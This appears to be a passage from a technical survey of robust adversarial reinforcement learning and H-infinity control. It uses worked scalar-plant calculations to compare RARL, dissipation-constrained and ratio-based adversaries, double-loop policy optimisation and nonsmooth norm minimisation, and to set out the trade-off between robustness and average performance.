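RARL's adversary, like that of Lutter and colleagues, has a cap on its force but no penalty on its energy. When the scalar plant starts from x = 1 under the game controller for γ = 1.44, the penalised adversary's force starts at 0.88 and shrinks with the state. An adversary that is only capped at 0.88 keeps pushing with that force, and the state settles 0.17 from rest. Every further step then adds 0.92 to the cost, so the undiscounted total is infinite.

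A capped adversary therefore makes a discount or a time limit almost unavoidable, and RARL uses both. The discount weakens the link between a finite cost and a stable loop, as the earlier calculations showed. A walker also earns its reward by moving forward, so it has no resting state with zero error, and the reward gives no obvious energy ratio to bound.

On a nonlinear plant, a policy that withstands forces up to the cap may fail just above it. A bound on the norm of a linear plant covers forces of every size, because doubling the force doubles the error. Pinto and colleagues interpret the cap as a risk setting, where a stronger adversary trains the policy for a worse percentile of outcomes, but they give no formula for converting a force into a percentile.

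In H-infinity control, an engineer can tell from the Riccati equation when the chosen level is out of reach. Capped games have limits too, but learning does not reveal them. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator can deliver at most 1. If the adversary's pushes are capped at c, its first full push moves the state from rest to 0.15c. At the next step, the plant would carry the state to 0.405c, the adversary can add another 0.15c, and the actuator can subtract at most 0.45. The state therefore grows without limit, whatever the controller does, if 0.405c exceeds 0.45, which happens when the cap is above 1.11. A program training at a cap of 1.2 would report only poor returns, and its user could not tell whether the task was impossible or the training was badly tuned.

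Finally, solving the linear game produces a certificate, the number P, which proves the energy bound for every disturbance when substituted into the identity from the third section. RARL produces two networks and a record of returns, but no such proof. If a method also trains a critic, the critic is the closest counterpart to P, but nobody has checked its values at states that training did not reach.

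### When the adversary finds no weakness

Any particular disturbance gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the bound can be very loose. The LQR controller of the scalar plant has a squared norm of 1.54, so a constant push, held for long enough, produces almost 1.54 units of error energy per unit of disturbance energy. An adversary that had settled on pushes of alternating sign would give a ratio of only 0.34, and independent random pushes would average 0.72. A rule of the form w = −Lx, applied from rest, would give no estimate, because it never pushes while the state is zero.

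A trained adversary can miss the worst case for similar reasons. It may have stopped improving too early, or have adapted to a policy that has since changed. An adversary that can push only on the foot cannot test the policy against a push on the torso, and one that observes only the current state cannot imitate a delay. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that a particular network did not find one with the training and forces it was given.

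Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, studied attacks on learned controllers for four-legged robots. They describe the robustness these controllers have shown so far as empirical and qualitative. Weaknesses are hard to find systematically, they explain, because the space of possible sequences is high-dimensional and the failures lie in a long tail. Even an adversary choosing among ten pushes at each of twenty moments has 10²⁰ possible sequences.

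### A dissipation inequality in the training objective

Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, begin from a practical problem with RARL. For a system that falls over easily, such as a double pendulum, learning to knock it down is much easier than learning to hold it up. A strong adversary can then end every run before the policy has learned anything. Their solution is to add a condition from nonlinear H-infinity theory to the objectives of both networks:

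expected F(next state) − F(state) ≤ ½(γ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

where r is the reward signal, which here plays the part of the error, and F is a function that is never negative and works like a store of energy. The left side is the increase in stored energy. Summing the inequality over a run, as with the scalar plant's identity earlier, shows that the total of ‖r‖ is at most γ² times the total of ‖w‖ if the store starts empty. For the scalar plant under the game controller, ½Px² is such a function, with squares in place of the sizes that Zhai and colleagues use.

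Zhai and colleagues fit F with a third network and subtract a multiple of any violation from each player's objective. This gives the policy a second goal besides its reward. The adversary is penalized for breaking the bound, whereas in H-infinity control it looks for the disturbances that break it. By their formula, a larger force even reduces the violation directly, as long as it does little damage. Such an adversary can prevent training from collapsing, but it tests the bound poorly.

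The guarantee does not hold for the neural approximation. The theorem requires F to be non-negative at every state, but training fits the network for F to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. The advantage averages zero over the policy's own actions, so it must be negative for some of them unless it is zero for all. The penalty also discourages violations without ruling them out, and the program calculates it only for states it has visited.

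The method may still help in practice, and Zhai and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. They scaled the mass of each of two body parts by ten factors between 0.1 and 1.9, giving 100 combinations. The table shows the number of combinations in which a policy failed in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, averaged over seven seeds. All methods used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO.

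| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no disturbance | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Adversary on the motors | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses from the test range | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| RARL with the dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The constraint improved on RARL in all four tasks, but on the first three it added only 3.5 to 4.8 combinations, fewer than RARL had gained over plain PPO. The improvement was large only on Hopper, where the best policy still failed the test in more than 60 of the 100 combinations. Zhai and colleagues conclude from Hopper that a single adversary does not consistently make policies more robust. Training with random masses, which needs no adversary, did better than RARL on three of the four tasks, but it had the advantage of training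 on the test conditions.

They also flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained only in simulation. Compared with a conventional PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the error, its integral and its rate of change, the policy reduced the average tracking error by 39 per cent in pitch and 63 per cent in roll but increased it by 40 per cent in yaw. The quadcopter also passed through two racing gates with payloads of 63 and 99 grams. These flights are good evidence that the policy transfers to hardware, but they do not show that the constraint was responsible, because the flight comparison did not include a policy trained without it.

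### An H-infinity constraint for walking robots

Researchers who train four-legged robots usually make them robust by pushing them at random in the simulator. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) object that forces drawn from a fixed distribution don't depend on what the robot is doing, so few of them push it into the states from which it could learn most, where it is about to fall but can still recover. Suppose a robot is vulnerable only to pushes within 15 degrees of one direction, and only during a tenth of its stride. A push with random direction and timing then has a 1 in 120 chance of exposing the weakness.

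Long and colleagues therefore train a disturber against the actor and place both under an H-infinity constraint, which limits the damage relative to the force that caused it, so a stronger push may do more damage before it violates the constraint. They enforce the constraint by dual gradient descent, which multiplies the violation by a weight and adds it to the objective. The method raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it once the constraint is met by a margin, so the designer does not have to guess the right weight in advance.

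This is closer to the H-infinity problem than RARL, because force and damage appear in the same condition. The program can enforce that condition only on the forces its own disturber produces, and only on average over the sampled runs. A different sequence of forces could violate it, so training does not guarantee that the network will always meet the condition.

In the hardware trials, people hit the standing robot with 3- and 5-kilogram balls, pushed it, pulled its leg while it climbed and descended stairs, dragged it off a high platform, and kicked it on a slope. In a harder task, the robot walked on its hind legs alone. Long and colleagues also filmed the robot on a greased floor under its built-in model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the robot's movements using a model.

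The trials cover disturbances that the simulator probably modeled only roughly, and a controller that survives them is robust in the ordinary sense. But a recording of a robot recovering doesn't show how often it recovers, and a ball's weight doesn't determine how hard it hits. The greased-floor test compares a learned policy with a conventional controller, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the H-infinity constraint. That would require a comparison with the same policy trained on random pushes or against an unconstrained disturber.

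### A penalised adversary for a quadrotor

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, restored the penalty on the adversary's energy. Their simulated quadrotor has to follow a moving target while the adversary applies forces along three axes. The payoff at each step is the flight cost minus γ² times the squared force, and both networks follow the gradient of a learned estimate of the discounted total payoff. The program raises γ when this estimate is positive and lowers it when negative, which is roughly equivalent to the engineer's search for the lowest achievable γ.

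A total at or below zero does not prove the discounted energy bound. The bound must hold for every disturbance, but the program estimates the total only for its own adversary, and a better adversary might make it positive. The flight cost also does not measure error energy, because it includes a constant bonus for each step in the air. In light wind the whole cost of a run is about −9, which is below γ² times any disturbance energy, however small γ is. A negative total may therefore show only that the quadrotor stayed in the air.

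The quadrotor flew 500 test runs in random wind up to a set speed. The table compares the robust method with two standard algorithms, DDPG and TD3, on the first of three target paths. Lower values are better. The robust method is built on TD3, so TD3 is the closest to a version without an adversary.

| Maximum wind, m/s | Cost, robust | Cost, DDPG | Cost, TD3 | Cost-to-disturbance ratio, robust | Cost-to-disturbance ratio, DDPG |
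|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.20 | −7.63 | −4.25 | 247 | 7874 |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.41 | 0.45 | 74 | 186 |
| 15 | −8.49 | −5.95 | 3.02 | 59 | 75 |
| 20 | −5.04 | 0.18 | 3.76 | 140 | 77 |

The robust policy had the lowest cost at every wind speed and on every path. DDPG kept closer to the target in light wind, with an average error of 0.12–0.13 metres compared with 0.16–0.17 for the robust policy. In the strongest wind, DDPG's error rose to 0.35–0.37 metres, while the robust policy's rose to 0.21–0.22.

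The two algorithms in the table, and two others that Lee and Lee tested, had trained in random wind of at most 5 m/s because they learned nothing useful in stronger wind. The tests at 20 m/s were therefore far outside their training conditions, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the adversarial game and how much from practice with stronger forces. The more interesting finding may be that an adversary made training under severe disturbance possible at all.

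Lee and Lee call the ratio in the last two columns an average H-infinity norm. They divide the cost by the squared disturbance and average over the runs, so the ratio depends on the weather conditions in those runs, unlike a true H-infinity norm, which is a maximum over all disturbances. The robust policy's ratio falls from 247 to 59 as the wind strengthens and then rises to 140, which is worse than DDPG's.

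### A ratio in place of a price

In 2026 the same researchers took the price away again. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, let the adversary maximise the discounted cost, J₁, divided by the discounted sum of its squared forces, J₂. They take the logarithm of this ratio, so the adversary changes its parameters in the direction

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂,

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to those parameters. A larger force pays only if the cost grows by a greater percentage than the squared force. The controller, for its part, simply follows the slope of J₁.

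Multiplying the expression by J₁ gives ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂, which is the adversary's direction in the penalised game when γ² equals the current ratio, J₁/J₂. The designer no longer has to choose γ² because the program resets it at every update. If the plant were linear and started at rest, the highest undiscounted ratio would be the squared H-infinity norm.

When the plant does not start at rest, the adversary can raise the ratio by pushing less. On the scalar plant, starting from x = 1 with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, the ratio is exactly (1 + K²)/L² as long as both totals are finite. It grows without limit as L shrinks towards zero, because the starting state causes some cost even without a disturbance. The program limits this effect by adding 1 to each of the two denominators, which Lee and Lee introduced to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. When both totals are well below 1, the adversary's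 objective in effect subtracts 1 for each unit of energy it uses. The units in which the designer measures cost and force therefore affect the training, even though the method has no explicit trade-off parameter.

Lee and Lee state that the ratio provides no formal H-infinity guarantee, since they evaluate it for one pair of policies and not over all disturbances. They also cap the adversary's force, as in RARL.

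They compared the method with six others on two simulated pendulums, with 20 seeds each, and removed the adversary for the tests. On the double pendulum, under a constant sideways force of 4, the method had an average cost of 2.63, against 5.13 for RARL, the best of the others. The pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for the five methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the training cap of 5, it fell in 78 per cent of runs, and the average cost was 7.29, against 8.01 for RARL. When the masses were changed instead, the method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for a method whose adversary occasionally replaces the controller's action.

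On the single pendulum, by contrast, the ratio method did worse than RARL and DDPG. Without any disturbance, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for DDPG. Under the largest force, it ranked third of the six methods in the main comparison, again behind those two. Lee and Lee conclude that the method's advantage is specific to the harder task, where a fall ends the run and an unrestrained adversary harms training most.

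One of the six comparison methods, ordinary DDPG with a random sideways force at every step and no learned opponent, is a control that the original RARL experiments lacked. On the double pendulum, it did better than RARL in eight of the nine mass combinations and under constant forces of up to 2, including no force, but RARL did better under forces of 4 and 6. Its average cost over all the mass combinations, 1.28, was not statistically distinguishable from the ratio method's 0.89. On the single pendulum, however, training with random pushes gave the highest worst-case cost of any method when the masses changed, 39.2 against 21.9 for RARL. A learned adversary can therefore help, but on at least one standard task random pushes protected against a wrong mass better than RARL did.

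## Keeping the system stable while both players learn

Most experiments with learned adversaries run in simulators, where the program can simply reset after a fall. On a physical machine, a single unstable controller tried during learning can wreck the equipment. An unstable run also has no finite cost to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested RARL's alternating scheme on linear plants, where the correct answer is known from theory. They gave the program exact gradients, so sampling noise could not affect the results. The scheme still destabilized the scalar plant from the third section, in two different ways.

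### An adversary with no best response

The controller plays u = −Kx, the adversary plays w = −Lx, and the adversary pays γ² = 2.0736 per unit of energy. The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. With f = 2.7 + 0.45K as before, each step multiplies the state by f + 0.15L, and the total cost from x = 1 is

C(K, L) = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (f + 0.15L)²),

provided the state shrinks.

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. Without a disturbance, the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step, so the controller is stabilising. If K stays fixed while the adversary improves, the cost rises from 37 at L = 0 to 51 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. At L = 2.467 the state stops shrinking. The cost has no maximum below this limit, so the adversary keeps raising L until the loop is unstable. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and the loop still became unstable.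 Near the limit, each update moves L by about 9.5 times the step size divided by the remaining distance, so with their step size, the next update crosses the limit once L is within 0.00003 of it.

The failure occurs because the controller's H-infinity norm, 1.91, is above γ. At the edge of stability the state stays constant, and at x = 1 each step adds 22.16 to the error energy and 6.08 to the disturbance energy. The ratio is 3.64, the square of the norm. The adversary's objective is the error energy minus 2.07 times the disturbance energy, so it rises by 9.5 at every step for as long as the adversary keeps applying the disturbance. Any controller whose norm is above γ allows this, so K = −4.6 is stabilising but not robustly stabilising.

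### A controller that exploits an outdated adversary

The other failure can still occur from a robustly stabilising start. At K = −6.6, the norm is 1.37, below the level of 1.44. The controller overcorrects, with f = −0.27, and the adversary's best response, L = −2.5606, exaggerates the overcorrection. Together, the two players multiply the state by −0.65 at each step, so the loop is still stable. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary reach this response in 100 updates, then held the response fixed while the controller learned.

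Against this fixed rule, the adversary's penalty subtracts 13.6x² from the cost of every step, leaving (K² − 12.6)x². That is negative for any K between −3.55 and zero, where the controller can lower its total cost by keeping the state away from zero. The total falls from 54 at K = −6.6 to 12 at K = −5 and −54 at K = −3. As K rises, the controller stops being robustly stabilising at about −4.95 and stops being stabilising at −3.78, after which only the adversary's pushes keep the state from diverging. At −2.92 those pushes become too weak, and the cost goes to minus infinity. The controller's problem has no finite solution, so a smaller step size only delays the failure.

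Against the equilibrium adversary (L = 0.8834), the same problem does have a finite solution among controllers that keep the state shrinking. The difficulty arises when one player learns for a long time while the other stays fixed.

Zhang and colleagues present both examples as failures of the conventional RARL scheme, but the examples depend on the energy penalty, which the original RARL lacks. It caps the adversary's force instead, so the controller cannot improve its score by making the adversary use more energy. A force of limited size also cannot make a linear plant diverge under a stabilising controller. The examples are better evidence about games with a penalised adversary, such as the one Lee and Lee used for their quadrotor.

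### One controller step for each best response

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a double loop:

1. Start from a robustly stabilising K.
2. Hold K fixed and improve the adversary, starting from L = 0, until it reaches its best response L(K).
3. Move K one step against the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that measures how widely the state varies.
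4. Return to step 2.

To state the limit on the step size, let P be the cost coefficient when the adversary plays its best response to the current K, and let S be the raised price of the next state, computed from P as in the third section. The step size η must satisfy

η ≤ 1 / (2‖R + BᵀSB‖),

where R is the weight on control effort. On the scalar plant the natural gradient is 2[(1 + 0.2025S)K + 1.215S]. At K = −6.6, S is 131 and the limit on η is 0.018. With that step size, K moves to −5.78, −5.66 and −5.59, and then on towards −5.4957. The first step points the same way as in the run that failed. The difference is that the adversary now responds again before the controller takes another.

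Zhang and colleagues prove that every K in the sequence is robustly stabilising and that the sequence converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N over N steps. It can converge faster near the equilibrium. They also prove that the adversary's inner loop converges without destabilising the system if its steps are small enough.

An engineer who knows the plant can check the starting controller with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. K is robustly stabilising exactly when some positive P makes this matrix negative definite:

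| | |
|---|---|
| 1 + K² + f²P − P | −0.15fP |
| −0.15fP | 0.0225P − 2.0736 |

For K = −6.6, P = 60 works. For K = −4.6, no P does.

Solving the inner loop fully at every round takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tried less demanding schemes in simulation. Taking one adversary step per controller step usually worked from a robustly stabilising start, and so did updating both players at once. But with some intermediate numbers of adversary steps, the scheme failed even from such a start. They have no proof for these variants and say it remains unclear what starting conditions the variants need.

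In the published conference reviews of Zhang and colleagues' paper, one reviewer fairly objected that classical robust control already gives the answer if the engineer knows the plant's matrices. Another called it a major weakness that the faster version of the algorithm cannot run without a model. The double loop is more useful for explaining when adversarial training is safe than for providing a new way to design a linear controller.

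### Why the steps never leave the safe set

In ordinary LQR, the cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches the edge of stability, so any method that lowers the cost at every step stays stable. In the game, lowering the cost does not guarantee stability. On the scalar plant, P is 54 at K = −6.6 and only 46 at K = −4.95, although −4.95 is within 0.005 of the edge of the robustly stabilising set. A program that only lowered the cost could cross that edge, beyond which the adversary's payoff is infinite.

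The double loop nevertheless stays inside, although nothing in it enforces the constraint. The same three authors called this property implicit regularisation in their 2019 paper on H2 control with an H-infinity guarantee. The scalar plant shows how it works. Keep S at its current value and, for a new gain K′ with f′ = 2.7 + 0.45K′, consider

1 + K′² + S(f′)².

This is a quadratic function of K′ that equals P at K′ = K, where its slope is the natural gradient. A step within the size limit moves K′ towards the bottom of the parabola without passing it, so the value drops below P. That inequality is another form of the semidefinite test, so the old P certifies the new controller. In the step from K = −6.6 to −5.78, the value falls from 54.1 to 35.7. With η = 0.04, more than twice the limit, a step from the same starting point would end at K = −4.80, outside the set.

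When the system has several states, the choice of update direction also matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that ordinary policy gradient updates may lose the required attenuation level even when they use the exact gradient. Implicit regularisation therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the problem.

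The result also extends to gradients estimated from sampled trajectories. The argument for a known model shows that the next controller passes the test, but the margin may be arbitrarily small, which leaves no room for estimation errors. At K = −6.6, for example, the edge is only 0.06 away. The proof for estimated gradients establishes a margin that holds throughout learning and bounds the number of samples needed. The program samples the two-player game because it cannot estimate the natural gradient of the original robust problem directly from trajectories. The result covers runs of a fixed number of steps, over which no linear plant can diverge. It therefore preserves the attenuation level for the run but does not address stability over unlimited time.

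For the scalar plant, we can calculate how much error the learning can tolerate. If the program takes the largest permitted step in each round, the double loop becomes policy iteration, which sets K to the best reply at the current S. Starting from K = −6.6, successive rounds give −5.78, −5.52 and −5.496. The robustly stabilising gains lie between −6.66 and −4.95, and an exact update from any of them lands between −5.87 and −5.50. Each update can therefore be off by as much as 0.5 and still give a robustly stabilising gain. If every update is off by 0.1, the final gain is about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Sun and Jia's proof for noisy plants, described earlier, establishes a similar tolerance more generally.

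This tolerance shrinks as the required attenuation increases. The robustly stabilising set is 1.72 wide at γ = 1.44 and 0.44 wide at γ = 1, and it vanishes at the lowest achievable γ.

### Finding a safe controller to start from

If a stabilising controller fails the semidefinite test, Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering its H-infinity norm before starting the game. Their program evaluates the norm at one gain on either side of the current one, uses the difference to estimate the slope, and changes the gain in the direction that lowers the norm. From K = −4.6, with their step size of 0.007, the norm falls from 1.91 to 1.44 in roughly 55 steps. After that, even the scheme in which each player takes one step at a time converges to the equilibrium.

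If the plant is unknown, the program can estimate the norm from data instead of computing it. Zhang and colleagues show that a version with noisy norm estimates makes training work on another example where it had failed. The method must still start from a stabilising controller, because the norm of an unstable loop is infinite. In 2020 they had not proved that the method would always find a robustly stabilising controller, and they listed this as an open problem.

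### The kink in the norm

Lowering the norm by gradient descent has a problem that the game avoids. The scalar plant's norm is lowest at a kink at K = −6, where its slope jumps from −0.56 to 0.26. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves K left by about 0.026 at a time until it passes −6, then moves it back by 0.056, and repeats this indefinitely. The slope never approaches zero, so the usual test for stopping, a slope near zero, is never met. In plants with several states, as Guo and Hu explain, the norm can also have a kink where two directions of disturbance at the same frequency are equally the worst.

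Gradually shrinking the steps solves the problem when there is only one gain. With several gains, the kink becomes a crease, and the gradients on its two sides point mostly across it. If they are (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), a program that takes steps of length 0.1 jumps back and forth across the crease and advances only 0.001 along it each time. The average of the two gradients, (0, 0.01), points along the crease.

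Goldstein's subgradient method takes the gradients at all controllers within a distance δ, finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages, and moves a distance δ in the opposite direction. If the shortest vector is zero, the method has found a stationary point at that resolution. As δ shrinks to zero, this condition becomes Clarke stationarity, the standard definition for functions with kinks. The controller K = −6 is Clarke stationary because weights of 0.68 and 0.32 on the slopes 0.26 and −0.56 give an average of zero.

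### When every stationary point is the best one

Guo and Hu prove that when the controller measures the whole state, a search that follows slopes cannot end at a poor local minimum, even though the norm is not a convex function of K. They write K as a product of one new matrix and the inverse of another, which makes the condition "norm at most γ" convex in the new variables. In those variables, a straight line leads from any controller to the best one. In terms of K, that line becomes a path along which the norm starts to fall at least as fast as the gap between the current norm and the lowest one. Every controller that is not optimal therefore has a direction in which the norm decreases.

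They also show that the search stays stable. The norm goes to infinity at the edge of stability, so it acts as a barrier, which the game's cost does not. On the scalar plant, every controller with a norm of at most 1.91 lies between K = −6.99 and K = −4.6, and the nearest unstable gain is 0.82 from that interval. Steps shorter than 0.82 therefore cannot make the loop unstable, and since each step lowers the norm, the same limit applies to the next one. This search can start from K = −4.6, although the alternating scheme failed from there.

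The proof assumes positive definite weights on the state and the control effort, a disturbance that acts on every state, and a starting controller that stabilises the system. Computing the shortest average exactly is hard, so Guo and Hu also analyse practical versions. One is gradient sampling, which the design package HIFOO already used. It picks nearby controllers at random, at least one more than the number of gains, and finds the shortest average of their gradients. This version reaches the lowest norm with probability one. Another version needs only values of the norm, which the program can estimate from experiments on an unknown plant. In a test with three states, it followed the model-based version closely but did worse when each estimate used fewer samples.

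Guo and Hu bound the number of steps until the shortest average is small. This is weaker than a bound on how quickly the norm approaches its minimum, which they could not give. On the scalar plant at K = −5.1 with δ = 1, the method uses slopes from both sides of the kink and finds an average of zero, although the norm there is 1.31 and the minimum is 0.912. A smaller δ solves this problem on the scalar plant, but Guo and Hu warn that in general the norm can be far above its minimum even when both δ and the shortest average are small.

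### Bounds on the remaining gap

Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, supply a bound on the gap itself. Their algorithm uses only values of the norm. In each round it minimises

norm of K + m × (distance from the previous K)².

The norm can curve downwards only to a limited degree among controllers below a given level, so a large enough m makes the sum bowl-shaped and a simple method can minimise it. An inner loop picks a random direction, compares the norm slightly ahead with the norm slightly behind, and moves accordingly in steps that gradually shrink. To come within ε of the lowest norm with a chosen probability, the algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to

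(number of gains) / ε³,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the permitted gap therefore multiplies the work by about eight.

Wang and Tang also prove that, with the same probability, every controller the search visits is stabilising. They note that an earlier analysis of the plain subgradient method, by Watanabe, Liao and Zheng, assumed this. Their result requires a disturbance that can reach every state and an exact value of the norm at each evaluation. No experiment on a real plant can provide exact values, and they leave noisy ones to future work. The algorithm's settings also depend on how steep and how curved the norm is, which an engineer without a model will not know.

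Controllers that measure only some outputs are harder to analyse because they carry an internal state. An engineer can double the values of that state and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the controller's behaviour. The norm is therefore constant along families of controllers. Tang and Zheng showed in 2023 that stationary points are optimal here too, but their result covers only exactly stationary points where the controller satisfies a nondegeneracy condition.

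*Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026) extends this to nearly stationary controllers. It removes the redundancy by choosing the internal coordinates so that one block of the certificate matrix P is the identity. Within a bounded region of such controllers, the gap to the best one is at most a constant times the length of the shortest average gradient at the controller. The controller must have as many internal states as the plant.

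To turn this into a convergence rate, Soleymani and Jaillet need an algorithm that stays among these normalised controllers, and they acknowledge that they have not proved that any does. Algorithms also use gradients from within a distance δ of the controller, whereas the bound concerns the gradient at the controller itself. They add an allowance for this difference, which goes to zero as δ does but can depend on the controller. For example, in the scalar plant at K = −5.99, the allowance is almost zero for δ below 0.01 and jumps to 0.82 as soon as δ reaches across the kink. The rate is therefore informative near a kink only if δ is smaller than the distance to it, and that distance would not be available to a program in advance.

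The task is much easier with a model. Soleymani and Jaillet also describe a bisection search over convex problems that returns a stabilising controller within ε of the best. If the lowest norm lies between 1 and 2, the search needs 12 convex tests to reach an accuracy of 0.01. Wang and Tang's bound for the simpler problem with full state measurement includes a factor of 1/ε³, which is a million at that accuracy.

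### How much of this applies to neural policies

All these guarantees apply to linear controllers of linear plants, and they depend on a change of variables that makes the design problem convex. No comparable change of variables is known for the weights of a neural network. The theory doesn't cover all linear controllers either. Wang and Tang note that the problem generally loses its hidden convexity when the designer prescribes the controller's structure, for example by letting each motor respond only to its own sensors. For a neural policy, nobody has shown that a stationary point of the worst-case cost is a good policy, let alone the best one.

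The stability results do not extend to neural networks either. The proof of implicit regularisation uses the adversary's exact best response to certify the next controller. A neural adversary only approximates that response and may miss the worst disturbance, in which case the certificate is not valid. There is also no general test, comparable to the semidefinite program, for whether a given network is a safe starting point.

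The linear results still suggest some precautions. A designer can start with a robust linear controller and let the network add a limited correction, and can let a penalised adversary re-optimise after every small change to the policy. RARL instead updates the policy several times against a fixed adversary, which drove the scalar plant from K = −6.6 into instability. Experiments would have to show whether this happens often with neural policies. The returns that RARL experiments usually report would not be enough to show this, because a policy that exploits an outdated adversary can score well until the adversary changes.

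## Setting the adversary's strength and counting the cost

The double loop converges to the solution of the game for whatever γ the designer chooses. A low γ makes the adversary strong and the controller conservative, which worsens performance on the nominal plant under ordinary random noise. The usual measure of this conservatism compares the controller's average cost under those conditions with that of LQR, which is the lowest any controller can achieve there.

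If noise shifts the scalar plant's state by an independent random amount of variance 1 at each step, the average cost per step is (1 + K²)/(1 − f²), where f = 2.7 + 0.45K as before.

| Design | Average cost | Extra over LQR | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR (γ infinite) | 32.2 | none | 1.24 |
| Game at γ = 2.88 | 32.3 | 0.1% | 1.20 |
| Game at γ = 1.44 | 32.9 | 2% | 1.08 |
| Game at γ = 1 | 35.4 | 10% | 0.955 |
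| Game at the lowest γ | 37.0 | 15% | 0.912 |

The average cost is flat around its minimum, so a small change in the LQR gain barely raises it, while the norm starts to fall at once. Going from LQR to γ = 1.44 lowers the norm by 13 per cent and raises the average cost by 2 per cent. Going on to γ = 1 lowers the norm by another 12 per cent but raises the cost by nearly 8 per cent.

### Choosing the level

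An engineer who has a bound on the model error can calculate γ from the small-gain theorem. For an engineer who instead knows the strength of the disturbance, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* gives a procedure for choosing γ. The adversary has limited average power and sees the current noise before acting, and a bisection search finds the γ at which it would use exactly that power. On the scalar plant with noise of variance 1, γ = 1.44 corresponds to an adversary that shifts the state with an average power of 0.39, and γ = 2.88 to one with an average power of 0.011. Only the ratio of the adversary's power to the noise's power matters, so an adversary of the same power calls for less caution on a noisier plant.

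In the same calculation, the game controller at γ = 1.44 has a worst-case average cost of 89.9 against noise plus an adversary of power 0.39, compared with 93.0 for LQR. Its cost is therefore 3.1 lower than LQR's when the adversary is present, but 0.7 higher when it is absent, so the game controller does better on average if such an adversary is present more than about 18 per cent of the time. Few engineers could estimate that probability exactly, but many could say whether it is nearer 1 per cent or 50.

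Someone with neither figure can find the lowest achievable γ and then choose a somewhat larger value. On the scalar plant, raising γ about 10 per cent above the minimum, to γ = 1, reduces the extra cost from 15 to 10 per cent and raises the norm by only 5 per cent.

If the result is still too cautious, the engineer can describe the uncertainty more precisely, which is the purpose of the structured singular value, or change what the design minimises. Mixed H2/H-infinity design minimises the average cost subject to a limit on the norm. For the scalar plant, a limit of 1.44 gives plain LQR, whereas the game at γ = 1.44 gives a controller that is more robust than the limit requires but has a 2 per cent higher average cost. However, according to *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, mixed controllers are often complicated to compute, and the engineer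 cannot estimate in advance how much average performance they sacrifice.

The paper compares H2, H-infinity, mixed and adversarially robust controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion. Under zero-mean noise the H2 controller did best, and the adversarially robust one came close. The adversarially robust controller did best against the worst-case adversary, which is the case it optimises. A more informative test added a slow sine wave to the mean of the noise, a disturbance that matched none of the designs exactly, and the adversarially robust controller again did best.

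### What makes robustness expensive

For the scalar plant, the extra average cost of any stabilising gain K over the LQR gain K* is exactly

(1 + b²P*)(K − K*)² / (1 − f²),

where P* is the LQR solution, 32.2, and b² = 0.2025. The distance between the game gain and the LQR gain shrinks roughly as 1/γ², so the extra cost shrinks as 1/γ⁴. Doubling γ from 1.44 to 2.88 does reduce it from 0.68 to 0.042, a factor of 16.

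For plants with several states, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* proves an upper and a lower bound on the extra cost, and both fall as 1/γ⁴. The upper bound grows when the plant is hard to control, meaning that inputs of a given energy can barely move the state in some direction. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the state of the LQR loop. Because the upper bound includes an unspecified constant, it shows trends but can't be used to calculate the extra cost for a given aircraft.

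Weak control can greatly increase the extra cost of robustness. Halving the actuator strength of the scalar plant, from 0.45 to 0.225, raises the extra cost at γ = 2.88 from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. The lowest achievable γ doubles to 1.81, so a level of 1.44 is no longer achievable. The paper's own example is a plant with two states, in which the input moves the second state directly and the first only through a coupling ρ. As ρ increased from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the robust and the H2 controller narrowed steadily.

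### Regret

An average over random noise says little about a particular run. Karapetyan and colleagues instead measure dynamic regret, which is the controller's cost minus the cost of a clairvoyant who knew the whole disturbance in advance. They bound the regret of H-infinity control by

k₁‖w − w*‖ + k₂‖w − w*‖²,

where w is the disturbance that occurred, w* is the worst case that the design assumed, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the plant. The result applies to starting states from which the worst case uses all the permitted energy.

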